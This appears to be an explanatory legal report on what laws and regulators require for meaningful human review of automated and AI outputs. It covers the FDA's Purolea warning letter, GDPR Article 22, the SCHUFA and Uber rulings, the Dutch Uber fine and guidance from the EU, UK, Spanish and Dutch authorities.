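# What regulators require when they demand meaningful human review of automated outputs

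## What does it mean to require human review?

Some laws require a person to check what software produces before it affects anyone, or to review it afterwards if someone objects. The software may be a simple rule, a statistical model or an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little or no human input. Its automated output may be a score, a recommendation, a decision or a document. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied one of these laws to AI agents in a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). The recipient, a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs, had used agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records, and nobody who knew the rules had checked these documents. The FDA wrote that if the company resumes production, an authorised member of its quality staff must review and clear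 anything an agent produces.

"Review and clear" could mean anything from reading every line against the regulations to skimming and signing. Each field of law narrows that range differently, and four fields come up most often when software produces the output.

### Four bodies of law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations may do with information about people. Article 22 covers important decisions about a person, such as whether to grant a loan or offer a job, that are solely automated, meaning no human took a meaningful part. Organisations may make such decisions only if the person has expressly consented, a contract makes it necessary, or EU or national law authorises it, according to *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The person can then demand human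 intervention, a review by someone on the organisation's side. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, and individuals can also go to court. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. The new test is whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement", a phrase that appears in *Article 22A*, an unofficial copy of the provision from the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

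Current good manufacturing practice (CGMP) is the set of binding US rules on making drugs, in Parts 210 and 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rules protect patients, who cannot tell by looking whether a cream is clean or contains what its label says. The outputs at issue are manufacturing documents, such as specifications, procedures and the master record that workers follow for each batch. The company's quality unit, which has the authority to approve or reject products, procedures and specifications, is responsible for them. FDA enforces the rules, mainly by inspecting factories.

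Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Many of them get their benefits through a Medicare Advantage plan, which a private insurer runs under contract with the government. Federal rules protect these members when a plan refuses to cover care, and members can appeal a refusal. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicare, enforces the rules. The output here is a prediction or recommendation about a patient, such as how many days they will need in a nursing facility, and any refusal that follows from it.

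The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, protect people and businesses that apply for credit. A lender that takes adverse action, meaning it refuses credit or changes the terms unfavourably, must give the applicant an explanation, whether the decision came from a loan officer or a scoring model. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *§ 1002.9 Notifications* generally gives the lender 30 days to notify the applicant and requires any reasons it gives to be specific. The CFPB's *§ 1002.16 Enforcement, penalties and liabilities* assigns enforcement to the banking regulators, the CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission, with the Attorney General handling cases that the agencies refer. It also lets an applicant sue for damages.

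### Which legal texts bind

The claim that "regulators require a human to review AI output" may be based on a statute, a regulation, guidance, a court ruling or an enforcement action, and these differ greatly in legal force.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, for example, treats a drug as adulterated if its maker's methods do not conform to CGMP. Congress left the definition of CGMP to FDA, and FDA defined it by regulation. A US regulation binds companies much as a statute does, provided the agency stays within the powers Congress gave it and follows a set procedure. The CFPB recently followed that procedure to amend Regulation B. It published a proposal in November 2025 and took comments until 15 December, receiving more than 64,000 according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026).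 The final rule, published on 22 April 2026 and effective 21 July, differed little from the proposal. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists changes to the rules on claims of unintentional discrimination, the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose lending programmes, but none to the duty to explain a refusal.

In the EU, a "regulation" such as the GDPR is itself legislation. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states adopt it together, and it applies directly in every member state.

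Guidance is an agency's published view of what a statute or regulation means, or of how the agency intends to apply it. It goes by names such as circular, bulletin, advisory opinion and policy statement, and an agency can usually issue or withdraw it without asking for comments first. On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 such documents through a single notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. One was its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), which dealt with lenders whose models are so complex that the lenders cannot tell why they refused someone. The CFPB said then that these lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own models is no defence.

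Withdrawing the circular did not change the underlying duty. ECOA still entitles an applicant to a statement of reasons, and only Congress can repeal that. Regulation B still requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones, and the CFPB can change that wording only through the slower process of proposal, comment and final rule. The circular only interpreted these two texts. In its notice, the CFPB likewise described guidance as "generally non-binding".

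The withdrawal did change how the CFPB enforces the law. The agency announced that it would cut enforcement back to what statutes require and give low priority to pursuing firms that departed from the withdrawn documents. A lender in 2026 therefore has less to fear from the CFPB than it had in 2023, though the statute and the duty to explain are the same. It still has to consider other regulators, as well as applicants, who generally have five years to sue. A 2025 article by the National Consumer Law Center explains to lawyers how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in such suits, since a judge may still find them persuasive. The CFPB also left itself room to reissue some of the documents, calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

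Guidance can count as a rule when Congress reviews agency actions. The Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress, reported on the withdrawal as a "major rule" in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025). The statute under which Congress reviews new agency rules defines a rule broadly enough to include many guidance documents. That definition affects what an agency must send to Congress, but it does not make a circular binding on lenders.

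A court ruling settles a dispute between parties, and a higher court's ruling also binds lower courts in how they read the text. The Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what the GDPR means. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, US judges interpret statutes themselves and no longer defer to an agency's reading merely because the wording is ambiguous. Claims that nobody has yet ruled on carry much less authority. If patients sue an insurer for letting software deny their care, their account is an allegation until a court makes a finding or the insurer admits it.

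Agencies take enforcement actions against particular parties, and only some of these actions are binding. A company must pay a data protection authority's fine unless a court overturns it. A warning letter is weaker. FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024) describes it as "informal and advisory", a way to give a firm notice and let it correct violations voluntarily before the agency turns to seizure, an injunction or prosecution. Because sending a warning letter does not commit FDA to any of these steps, FDA does not consider it a final action that can be challenged in court. A federal appeals court in Washington agreed, according to FDAnews' *FDA Warning Letters Are Not Final Actions, Court Rules* (2012), so a company that thinks FDA has misread a regulation in a warning letter cannot sue over the letter itself.

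The Purolea letter is thus good evidence of what FDA inspectors will expect from other companies, but it is not new law. The binding text is the 1978 regulation that the letter cites. The letter was new in applying that regulation to a company's use of AI. According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), earlier warning letters about AI concerned whether an AI product was itself a medical device that FDA regulates.

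### Five questions about any duty to review

Suppose a city housing office uses a model to score applications for emergency rent support, and a rule requires "human review" of refusals. The office knows very little about what it must do until it has answers to five questions.

1. Who must review? A temporary clerk and an experienced caseworker are both human. A rule may ask for training, professional qualifications, seniority, or independence from whoever made the first decision.
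2. What must they look at? The reviewer might see only the score, or the score with the model's stated reasons, or the applicant's own papers. Someone who sees only the score can check little more than whether a colleague copied it correctly.
3. When? Review before the refusal goes out covers every applicant. Review on request covers those who know they can ask, and by then the rent may be overdue.
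4. With what power to change the result? The reviewer may be free to reverse the refusal, or may only be able to correct a typing error and run the model again. Power on paper can also differ from power in practice. If each reversal takes a written justification and each confirmation takes one click, most reviewers will notice.
5. What record proves it? A signature proves that someone signed. A note of which papers the reviewer read, and why they agreed or disagreed with the model, proves a good deal more. Offices can also track the override rate, the share of automated outputs that reviewers change, but a rate near zero is ambiguous: the model may be excellent, or nobody may be paying attention.

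Few legal texts settle all five questions. When a text leaves one open, the organisation has to choose an answer, and a regulator or judge may later decide whether its choice counts as review.

### The vocabulary of review

Per-item review means that a person examines every output before it takes effect. For example, a drug maker's quality unit reads each batch's production record before the company releases the batch. FDA cited Purolea for neglecting this step.

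Under review by exception, a person examines only the outputs or entries that a validated system flags as unusual. "Validated" means that someone has tested the system for that purpose and documented the result. Validation matters because the reviewer never sees what the system lets through. The CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B describes lenders that use a similar method. Their scoring system approves or refuses the clear cases, and a person judges the applications in the "gray band" between them.

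Two further terms, from engineering and military usage, describe whether a system waits for a person's approval before it acts. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, it does. For example, an AI agent prepares a payment to a supplier, but no money moves until an accountant approves it. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts while a person monitors it and can step in. The agent pays suppliers without waiting, and the accountant watches the list of payments and can freeze the account. Payments therefore continue even when the accountant is at lunch.

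Token review, or rubber-stamping, is approval by a person who does not assess the case or cannot change the result, like a caseworker who confirms forty refusals in a row without opening a file. A system can have a human in the loop, because the action waits for a click, and still produce only token review. The German lawyer Thomas Helbing discusses this problem in his guide *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*. In his reading of Article 22, a purely formal confirmation is not enough, and a person with genuine authority to decide must actually step in.

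Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can affect even a conscientious reviewer who has the time and authority to disagree. A driver shows it by following the navigation system past a road-closed sign. In *What You're Not Told by AI*, an opinion piece on the blog of a pharmaceutical engineering society, David Hubmayr explains that AI-written documents encourage this bias because they look complete and professional. They lack the usual surface signs of error, so a procedure can omit a mandatory step with nothing on the page to show the gap. Hubmayr treats the Purolea case as an example, but the facts in FDA's letter fit simple ignorance of the law at least as well, since the owner told investigators that the agent had never mentioned the legal requirement. Someone who does not know that a rule exists cannot notice that a document omits it,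 however carefully they read.

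## When does EU law say a machine decided alone?

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Because of the word "solely", the article does not apply if a person took a real part in the decision. The organisation then does not need to rely on one of the article's exceptions or provide its safeguards, although the rest of the GDPR still applies. A company accused of breaking the article therefore has an incentive to point to an employee who looked at the case, and a court has to decide whether that employee made any difference.

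The leading ruling, *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that Article 22(1) of the GDPR applies only when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

### Decisions and their effects

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly. They relied on recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles, which gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. An act can count as a decision even if nobody calls it one, such as blocking a driver's account or, in some circumstances, calculating a number.

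The software need not be sophisticated for Article 22 to apply. Most disputes involve profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their reliability or finances, but the article also covers automated decisions made without it. Four Covington lawyers, writing in Privacy Laws & Business (2025), give the example of a speeding fine based purely on a speed camera's evidence, which would be an automated decision but not necessarily profiling. It would involve profiling if the authority monitored the driver's habits over time and used them to set the amount.

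A legal effect is a change in someone's legal position, such as the end of a contract or the loss of an entitlement. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to define. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled on SyRI, a system Dutch authorities used to combine their data and identify people worth investigating for fraud. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) reports that the judges found a risk report had no legal effect but did significantly affect the private life of the person it concerned. They left open whether Article 22 covered such reports, because they could decide the case on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

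Small, repeated decisions are especially hard to judge against Article 22's threshold. When a ride-hailing app offers a trip to one driver, others nearby lose a few euros' work, which is minor compared with being refused a loan. Over a year, though, the same software largely determines a driver's income. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, proposes that missing out on a single transaction should fall below the threshold, while being flagged, ranked lower or penalised should cross it, because these change a person's standing in the system and so their later chances. Mike also argues that a series of automated steps can cross the threshold together even if no single step does. These are a scholar's proposals, but the issue has also arisen in a collective claim against Uber, in which WIE International alleges that the company's automated pay-setting and ride allocation both breach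 Article 22.

### A ban with three exceptions

Article 22(1) is worded as a "right", and for some years scholars disagreed about whether companies could make solely automated decisions until somebody invoked that right, or were prohibited from making them from the outset. The EU's national data protection authorities read the article as a prohibition in joint guidelines (WP251), last revised in February 2018. According to Mike, most scholars agreed with them and a minority disagreed.

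The CJEU settled in the SCHUFA judgment that the provision is "a prohibition in principle", which an organisation can infringe even if the person affected never objects. This matters in practice because someone whom a website rejects in four seconds may suspect that no human saw the application, but someone who gets a letter a week later has no way of telling. Mike points out that a duty to object would have most burdened the people least able to object.

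Article 22(2) lifts the ban when the person consents, when the decision is necessary for a contract, or when EU or national law authorises it. A law that authorises such decisions must itself set out suitable measures to protect the person. The conditions are stricter for sensitive information such as health data or political opinions. The person must have explicitly consented to the use of that information, or a law must allow it for reasons of substantial public interest.

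The legal ground of "legitimate interests" is not among the exceptions to the ban in Article 22, as the Covington lawyers note. Businesses can often rely on this ground to process personal data without asking, provided the individual's interests do not outweigh theirs. A lender might use it to keep a record of late payments, but could not use it to let software refuse loans on its own.

The exception for national law is also narrower than it looks. In SCHUFA the CJEU held that a statute authorising automated decisions must itself comply with the GDPR's general principles and with its rules on when processing is lawful. The statute cannot, for instance, permanently fix the result of weighing a company's interests against an individual's.

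### Token involvement in the regulators' guidelines

An organisation that fits none of the exceptions can still comply with the law by involving a person in the decision. The regulators' guidelines, WP251, explain how real that involvement must be. The Article 29 Working Party, a joint body of the national authorities, wrote them, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them in 2018. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they come from the authorities that impose the fines.

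Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the Uber and Ola cases, summarises the central passage as requiring that human involvement be meaningful, not merely symbolic, and come from someone authorised and competent to change the decision. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a Dutch law blog, reproduce another passage, under which a decision is not solely automated if a person assesses the process and takes other factors into account in making the final decision.

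Under the guidelines, a reviewer needs both authority and competence. A call-centre worker who sees that a refusal is wrong but has no permission to reverse it would not qualify, and neither would a branch manager who has permission but does not know what the score measures. The reference to other factors adds a separate condition, since a person who sees only the output has nothing to weigh against it.

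The passages give no figure for how long a reviewer should spend and no indication of how weighty the other factors must be. They also do not directly address a decision that passes through two companies, one with the software and the other with the human.

### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

That last arrangement came before the CJEU. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that tells businesses how likely a consumer is to meet future payments. SCHUFA estimates this by assuming that a person will behave as others with comparable characteristics have. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added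 that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions.

The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it.

When a decision falls under Article 22, the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Wiesbaden judges worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, OQ would get no such explanation. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had decided nothing, and the lender might owe her one but could not supply it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated her score.

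On 7 December 2023 the CJEU held that the score was itself the decision, finding the concept of a decision broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. All sides accepted that the calculation was profiling, and it was plainly automated. The effect on OQ was significant because, on the Wiesbaden court's findings, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Producing a score therefore falls under Article 22(1) where the score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit. The CJEU also accepted that treating the score as only a preparatory act would leave a gap, because companies could get round Article 22 by dividing the work among themselves.

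To determine whether the decision was solely automated, the judges looked only at SCHUFA's calculation, in which no person took part. They did not ask what a loan officer at the bank did with the score, how long that took, or whether the officer could have approved the loan. They considered the officer's role only when assessing the score's effects, where they asked how heavily the bank relied on it. The score may therefore fall under Article 22 even if an employee of the lender handles every application personally.

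Advocate General Pikamäe had been more direct about this in a non-binding opinion in March 2023. According to Biber, he thought the score "tends to predetermine" the lender's answer, so the lender's own step has a "purely formal character". He also wanted the third party to rely on the score "in accordance with consistent practice". The CJEU's formulation lacks those words, but its reliance on refusal in almost all cases is close to the same requirement.

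As a result, producing such a score is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. SCHUFA's contracts are with businesses, not the people it scores, so the most likely exception was authorisation by national law. Germany has such a law, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it qualified, because it regulates the use of scores, not their creation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

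DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the judgment, the Hamburg data protection commissioner published an opinion on what the ruling meant for AI. The commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that do the preparatory work for a decision. The court's reasoning could therefore also apply to an employer whose software ranks job applicants before a manager chooses among them.

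### Uber and Ola: what the reviewers could prove

Drivers from the United Kingdom, backed by the App Drivers & Couriers Union, sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in Amsterdam. Uber had permanently closed four of the drivers' accounts, alleging fraud. The software and the reviewers belonged to the same company, and the dispute was about whether the reviewers had done anything.

*Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, sets out the process that Uber described. Software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. One sign of possible fraud, Biber reports, was a driver repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision, which had to be unanimous. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's signal to confirm or rule out fraud.

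On paper this meets every part of the WP251 test. The Dutch law firm De Clercq reports that in March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's explanation and found "meaningful human intervention". WageIndicator's *March 2021* also reports that the court relied on a unanimous decision by two employees.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers. It held that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", so the deactivations were solely automated and Uber had infringed Article 22. The quotation is from Fountain Court (2023), a note by a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer.

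The appeal judges did not hold that two reviewers with a protocol could never be enough. Uber lost because it could not show what its reviewers had done in these cases. Several things told against it:

- Uber's own privacy statement listed the deactivation of users for fraud as an example of automated decision-making.
- The messages to the three drivers were general and named no particular conduct. Someone who had investigated a driver could presumably have said what the driver did.
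- Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced the outcome. An account in the AI Incident Database adds that it left their qualifications unclear.
- Nothing showed that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the judges also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and only then decided whether to make it permanent.

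The appeal court accepted the human involvement in the fourth driver's case as sufficient. Uber had told this driver which behaviour led to the deactivation, and it stated without contradiction that someone had interviewed the driver in person beforehand. BDK Advokati reports that this made it plausible enough that a human had really intervened. The Article 22 claim failed, as did the request for an explanation. The interview was the visible difference between this claim and the other drivers' claims against Uber in the same judgment.

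BDK Advokati concludes that people must have a real chance to state their views before the decision. That may go further than the ruling, because Article 22(1) contains no duty to interview anyone, and a reviewer could in principle study a file thoroughly without speaking to the driver. An interview is useful evidence because it is hard to fake and, unlike a protocol, shows that a person engaged with the particular driver. A detailed case note might have served Uber as well, but there was none.

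The Court of Appeal gave two further judgments that day. Biber reads the three together as treating several of Uber's and Ola's processes as automated decisions, including ride allocation, price calculation and the "fraud probability score". The drivers in these cases mainly wanted an explanation, and the judges mostly granted it, rejecting the companies' argument that trade secrecy justified withholding everything. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay EUR 584,000 after it failed to comply, according to a record kept by the EU agency Eurofound.

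Metikoš welcomes the result but criticises the appeal judges for confining the right to an explanation to decisions that are solely automated under Article 22. A person who gets a bad decision from a human who relied heavily on an algorithm would have no such right, though the algorithm may have mattered just as much. The Austrian data protection authority had taken a wider view in 2020. Eight months after the Amsterdam rulings, SCHUFA closed part of this gap by treating a sufficiently influential score as an automated decision in its own right.

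### The Dutch fine of 2026

The Amsterdam judges dealt with only four drivers, but the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has since fined Uber EUR 824,990,000 over its practice across Europe. It announced the fine on 21 August 2026, in a decision dated 17 August. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that only one GDPR fine has been larger, the EUR 1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

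The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority led the investigation and the CNIL cooperated. The same complaint had already led to fines of EUR 10 million in 2023, for informing drivers poorly, and EUR 290 million in 2024, for sending data outside the EU.

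The conduct dates from 2018 to 2022. Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking a detour to inflate the fare or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Low customer ratings also led to suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent deactivation. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the finding rests on the "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The decisions affected drivers significantly because a blocked account kept them from working and earning through the app. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation.

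Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and let drivers contest suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it closed no account for fraud without a human review. The authority found that computers sometimes permanently deactivated drivers for low ratings, but Uber said it had never automated a permanent deactivation. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 drivers deactivated for low ratings in Europe in 2021. That figure covers only one of the five years and leaves out the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which may well have been far more common.

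Uber has appealed. As of 8 October 2026 no court had given a final decision, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, which also reports that Uber has stopped the violations.

Even upholding the fine in full would not settle how much human review is enough. The authority found no human review, so nobody had to judge whether a reviewer was competent or had looked at the right papers. The 2023 Court of Appeal ruling remains the better guide to weak review, although it concerned only a handful of drivers. The appeal against the fine could change that. If Uber produces evidence that employees looked at the permanent deactivations for low ratings, the judges will have to assess the quality of their review.

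The authority treated temporary suspensions as decisions in their own right, so a company cannot assume it is safe to let software act immediately and have a person check later. A driver whom the software locks out on Friday has lost the weekend's earnings by the time someone opens the file on Monday. Banks that freeze accounts on a fraud alert do much the same, though some may have a law that authorises it.

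### The test, and the doubt SCHUFA leaves

The cases support a test along these lines. The first question is which step fixes the outcome in practice, whichever company carries it out. The second is whether, before the outcome took effect, a person with the power and competence to change it considered the individual case and took account of something besides the software's output. The organisation must be able to show that this happened in the disputed case, and describing its usual procedure is not enough.

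The parts of that test carry different legal weight. The CJEU's instruction to look for the step that determines the outcome binds every court in the EU. The demand for evidence about the individual case comes from a Dutch appeal court, which judges elsewhere need not follow. The requirements of power, competence and attention to other factors come from guidance, and the point about timing comes from a fine that is under appeal.

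SCHUFA is hardest to reconcile with the other sources when a person does consider the score. Suppose a lender's loan officers see a credit agency's score, but also read each applicant's bank statements, sometimes telephone applicants, and have full authority to lend. Over a year they refuse 95 per cent of applicants with low scores, because the score is reliable and the statements usually support it. Under WP251 these refusals are not solely automated, since competent people weighed other factors. Yet a low score was followed by a refusal in almost all cases, which is the fact the CJEU relied on.

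The judgment can be read in two ways. On the first reading, "draws strongly" describes how the lender reasons, and the high refusal rate was only evidence of that reasoning. The officers' independent work would then rebut the inference, and the score would count as information, not as a decision. On the second, the test is how reliably a low score leads to a refusal, whatever happens in between. The text gives the second reading some support, because the judges never looked inside the bank's process. The first is a better fit for their purpose, which was to stop companies from evading Article 22 by splitting a decision in two. It also avoids an odd result of the second reading, that a more accurate score is more likely to be unlawful.

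Under either reading, the legal status of an agency's score depends on what its customers do with it. The same score could be an automated decision when a bank refuses everyone below a cut-off, but only information when a bank does not. The agency may be unable to tell how a customer uses its scores. The score can also count as an automated decision when the lender's refusal of the same application does not, if the lender's officer did enough to make the refusal a human decision but still relied heavily on the score.

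How the judgment applies when one organisation both calculates the score and uses it is even less clear. Much of the CJEU's reasoning concerned a situation with three parties, where the person could not get an explanation from either company. An employer that scores applicants with its own model has the information and can explain it, so that part of the reasoning does not apply. The Hamburg comparison suggests that some regulators will apply the ruling anyway.

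Verfassungsblog (2023) stressed a week after the judgment that SCHUFA's score counted as a decision because of a factual finding. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always follow a low score. Another court, with evidence of lenders who often do not, could examine the same kind of score and find that a person had decided.

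## What must the reviewer do under EU and UK data protection law?

The legal effect of human review depends on whether it happens before or after a decision takes effect. If someone takes a real part in the decision before it takes effect, it is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. If nobody does, but an exception permits the decision, the person affected can ask for a human to review it afterwards.

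These duties are easy to confuse because the terms for them vary. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority until September 2026, calls the human role before the decision "human involvement" and the review after it "human intervention". The Dutch authority uses "meaningful human intervention" for review before the decision too, as the Amsterdam District Court did in the Uber case.

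### Review before the decision and review after it

Article 22(3) creates the later right, which applies to decisions based on the person's consent or on a contract. The organisation must offer "at least" human intervention, a chance for the person to express a point of view, and a way to contest the decision, according to the pre-reform UK text reproduced in Fieldfisher's *Article 22 GDPR*.

In the EU, human review after a decision does not lift the ban on solely automated decisions in Article 22(1). Suppose an insurer's software cancels policies on its own, and a skilled team carefully reconsiders every complaint. The team satisfies Article 22(3), but the cancellations are still solely automated, so the insurer needs one of the three exceptions to the ban. If staff instead properly assess every cancellation before it goes out, Article 22 does not require a second review, though insurance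 law may entitle customers to one.

In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of a draft on automated decision-making (ADM), the ICO expects reviewers at both stages to be trained to understand the system and to have the authority to change the result. After a challenge, the reviewer should also weigh any new evidence the person sends. Random checks by the organisation do not satisfy this duty, because the person affected must be able to start the review. The organisation has a month to act on a request and can take two more if the case is complex. That timescale may suit a tax dispute, but a rejected job applicant could win the challenge after someone else has started the job.

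### What a firm would have to show

Several authorities have published criteria for judging a reviewer. Spain's AEPD lists its criteria in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, put a draft out for comment in March 2025 and announced the result that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The ICO's criteria are in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), another part of its draft of 31 March 2026. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) in May. None of these binds a court, and the EDPS offers its checklist for self-assessment, not as a test of compliance.

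A reviewer first needs authority over the result. The AEPD gives the example of a parole application accompanied by a report that includes a software prediction of the prisoner's risk of reoffending. A prison officer handles the case but can change neither the prediction nor the decision, so the officer's involvement does not count as human review. Only the judge could be the reviewer. A firm would have to show that its reviewers' written duties include overriding the system, which is on the EDPS checklist, and that the software lets them do it. Examples of decisions that reviewers reversed would be better evidence than either.

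Competence means being able to judge both the case and the system. For an automated diagnosis, the AEPD expects a health professional from the relevant specialty. The ICO wants reviewers to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Qualifications and training records are the obvious evidence of competence, but a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete, so the EDPS advises organisations to reconsider their oversight whenever they update the system.

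The authorities differ slightly on what information the reviewer should consider. The ICO expects the reviewer to take into account the data and factors behind the decision. It accepts as meaningful an example in which a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late and a human resources manager reviews that data before issuing a warning, although the manager apparently consulted only the system's own records. The AEPD would also give reviewers any other data they consider necessary, including context that the system ignored. The EU guidelines, WP251, include an example in which the reviewer considers other factors too. A firm operating in both the EU and the UK would be safer showing that its reviewers could open the full file and did so.

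Time is the easiest criterion to check with arithmetic. The AEPD gives the example of someone who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day. That is about 21 pages a minute over an eight-hour day with no other work. Review must also happen before the organisation applies the decision, which leaves no time for it in some cases, such as deciding whether to let a passenger board a flight. A firm would need figures on how many cases each reviewer handles and how long they spend on each. The EDPS suggests setting a maximum workload per shift and giving reviewers no other duties during oversight work.

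Independence concerns pressure on the reviewer. The AEPD warns that an organisation may have spent so much on a system that nobody wants to question it, or may limit how many results a reviewer can dispute. It also lists personal disadvantage for reviewers who disagree, and deference to the machine. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO similarly said reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. A firm could show this by producing performance targets that do not count overrides against reviewers. The EDPS would also let reviewers halt the whole system, without reprisal, if they suspect a wider fault.

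Finally, the firm needs records of the human review. The ICO expects firms to record how the human took part in each decision. WP251 tells organisations to record the degree and stage of human involvement in their data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of personal data. Uber lost its Amsterdam appeal largely because it lacked evidence about individual cases. In 2019 the ICO warned that if reviewers routinely agree with the system's outputs and cannot show that they genuinely assessed them, their decisions may count as solely automated.

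The EDPS has some practical ways to produce such evidence:

- log every override and analyse the reasons
- audit a fixed share of decisions, for example 10 per cent, including favourable ones
- plant deliberate errors to see whether reviewers catch them
- test from time to time how reviewers decide without the system's help.

These audits check the quality of review and cannot replace it. The ICO wants its criteria applied to every decision about a person, and it rejects ad hoc spot checks because no human is involved in the unchecked decisions. For the same reason, an organisation cannot avoid the rule through review by exception. If a bank's staff examine only the loan refusals that software flags as unusual, the remaining refusals are solely automated, however good the flagging is.

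The Dutch authority is more openly doubtful about what human review can achieve. Its draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), notes that humans do not always reach decisions in a better or more transparent way than algorithms do. It adds that the more a responsible decision depends on human insight, experience or intuition, the less appropriate it is to leave the decision to an algorithm alone. Several organisations that commented asked what legal status the document would have, and some asked about the later review under Article 22(3), according to *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), a summary of the responses.

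The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has since cited its guidance in a letter to the Dutch tax administration about software that selects people for closer checks. This suggests how guidance can gain influence without binding anyone. The authority had advised in October 2024 that public bodies may use such software without a specific law, provided that they investigate and counter the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically. The purpose, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), is to let officials assess the selected cases with meaningful human intervention.

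### The UK's permission with safeguards

Until 5 February 2026, the UK had the same ban as the EU, with much the same exceptions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* then replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026).

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision, which the EU text does not. It is a decision made without "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The ICO explains that profiling is often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the result. The article does not define "meaningful", so the regulator's criteria still matter.

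The larger change is that organisations no longer need an exception to make most solely automated decisions, provided they offer the safeguards in Article 22C. A British lender, unlike a French one, can therefore now rely on its legitimate interests to let software refuse loans. *Rights of the data subject*, the official text, requires the organisation to give the person information about the decision and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO reads the information duty as requiring an explanation of the particular outcome, beyond a general privacy notice.

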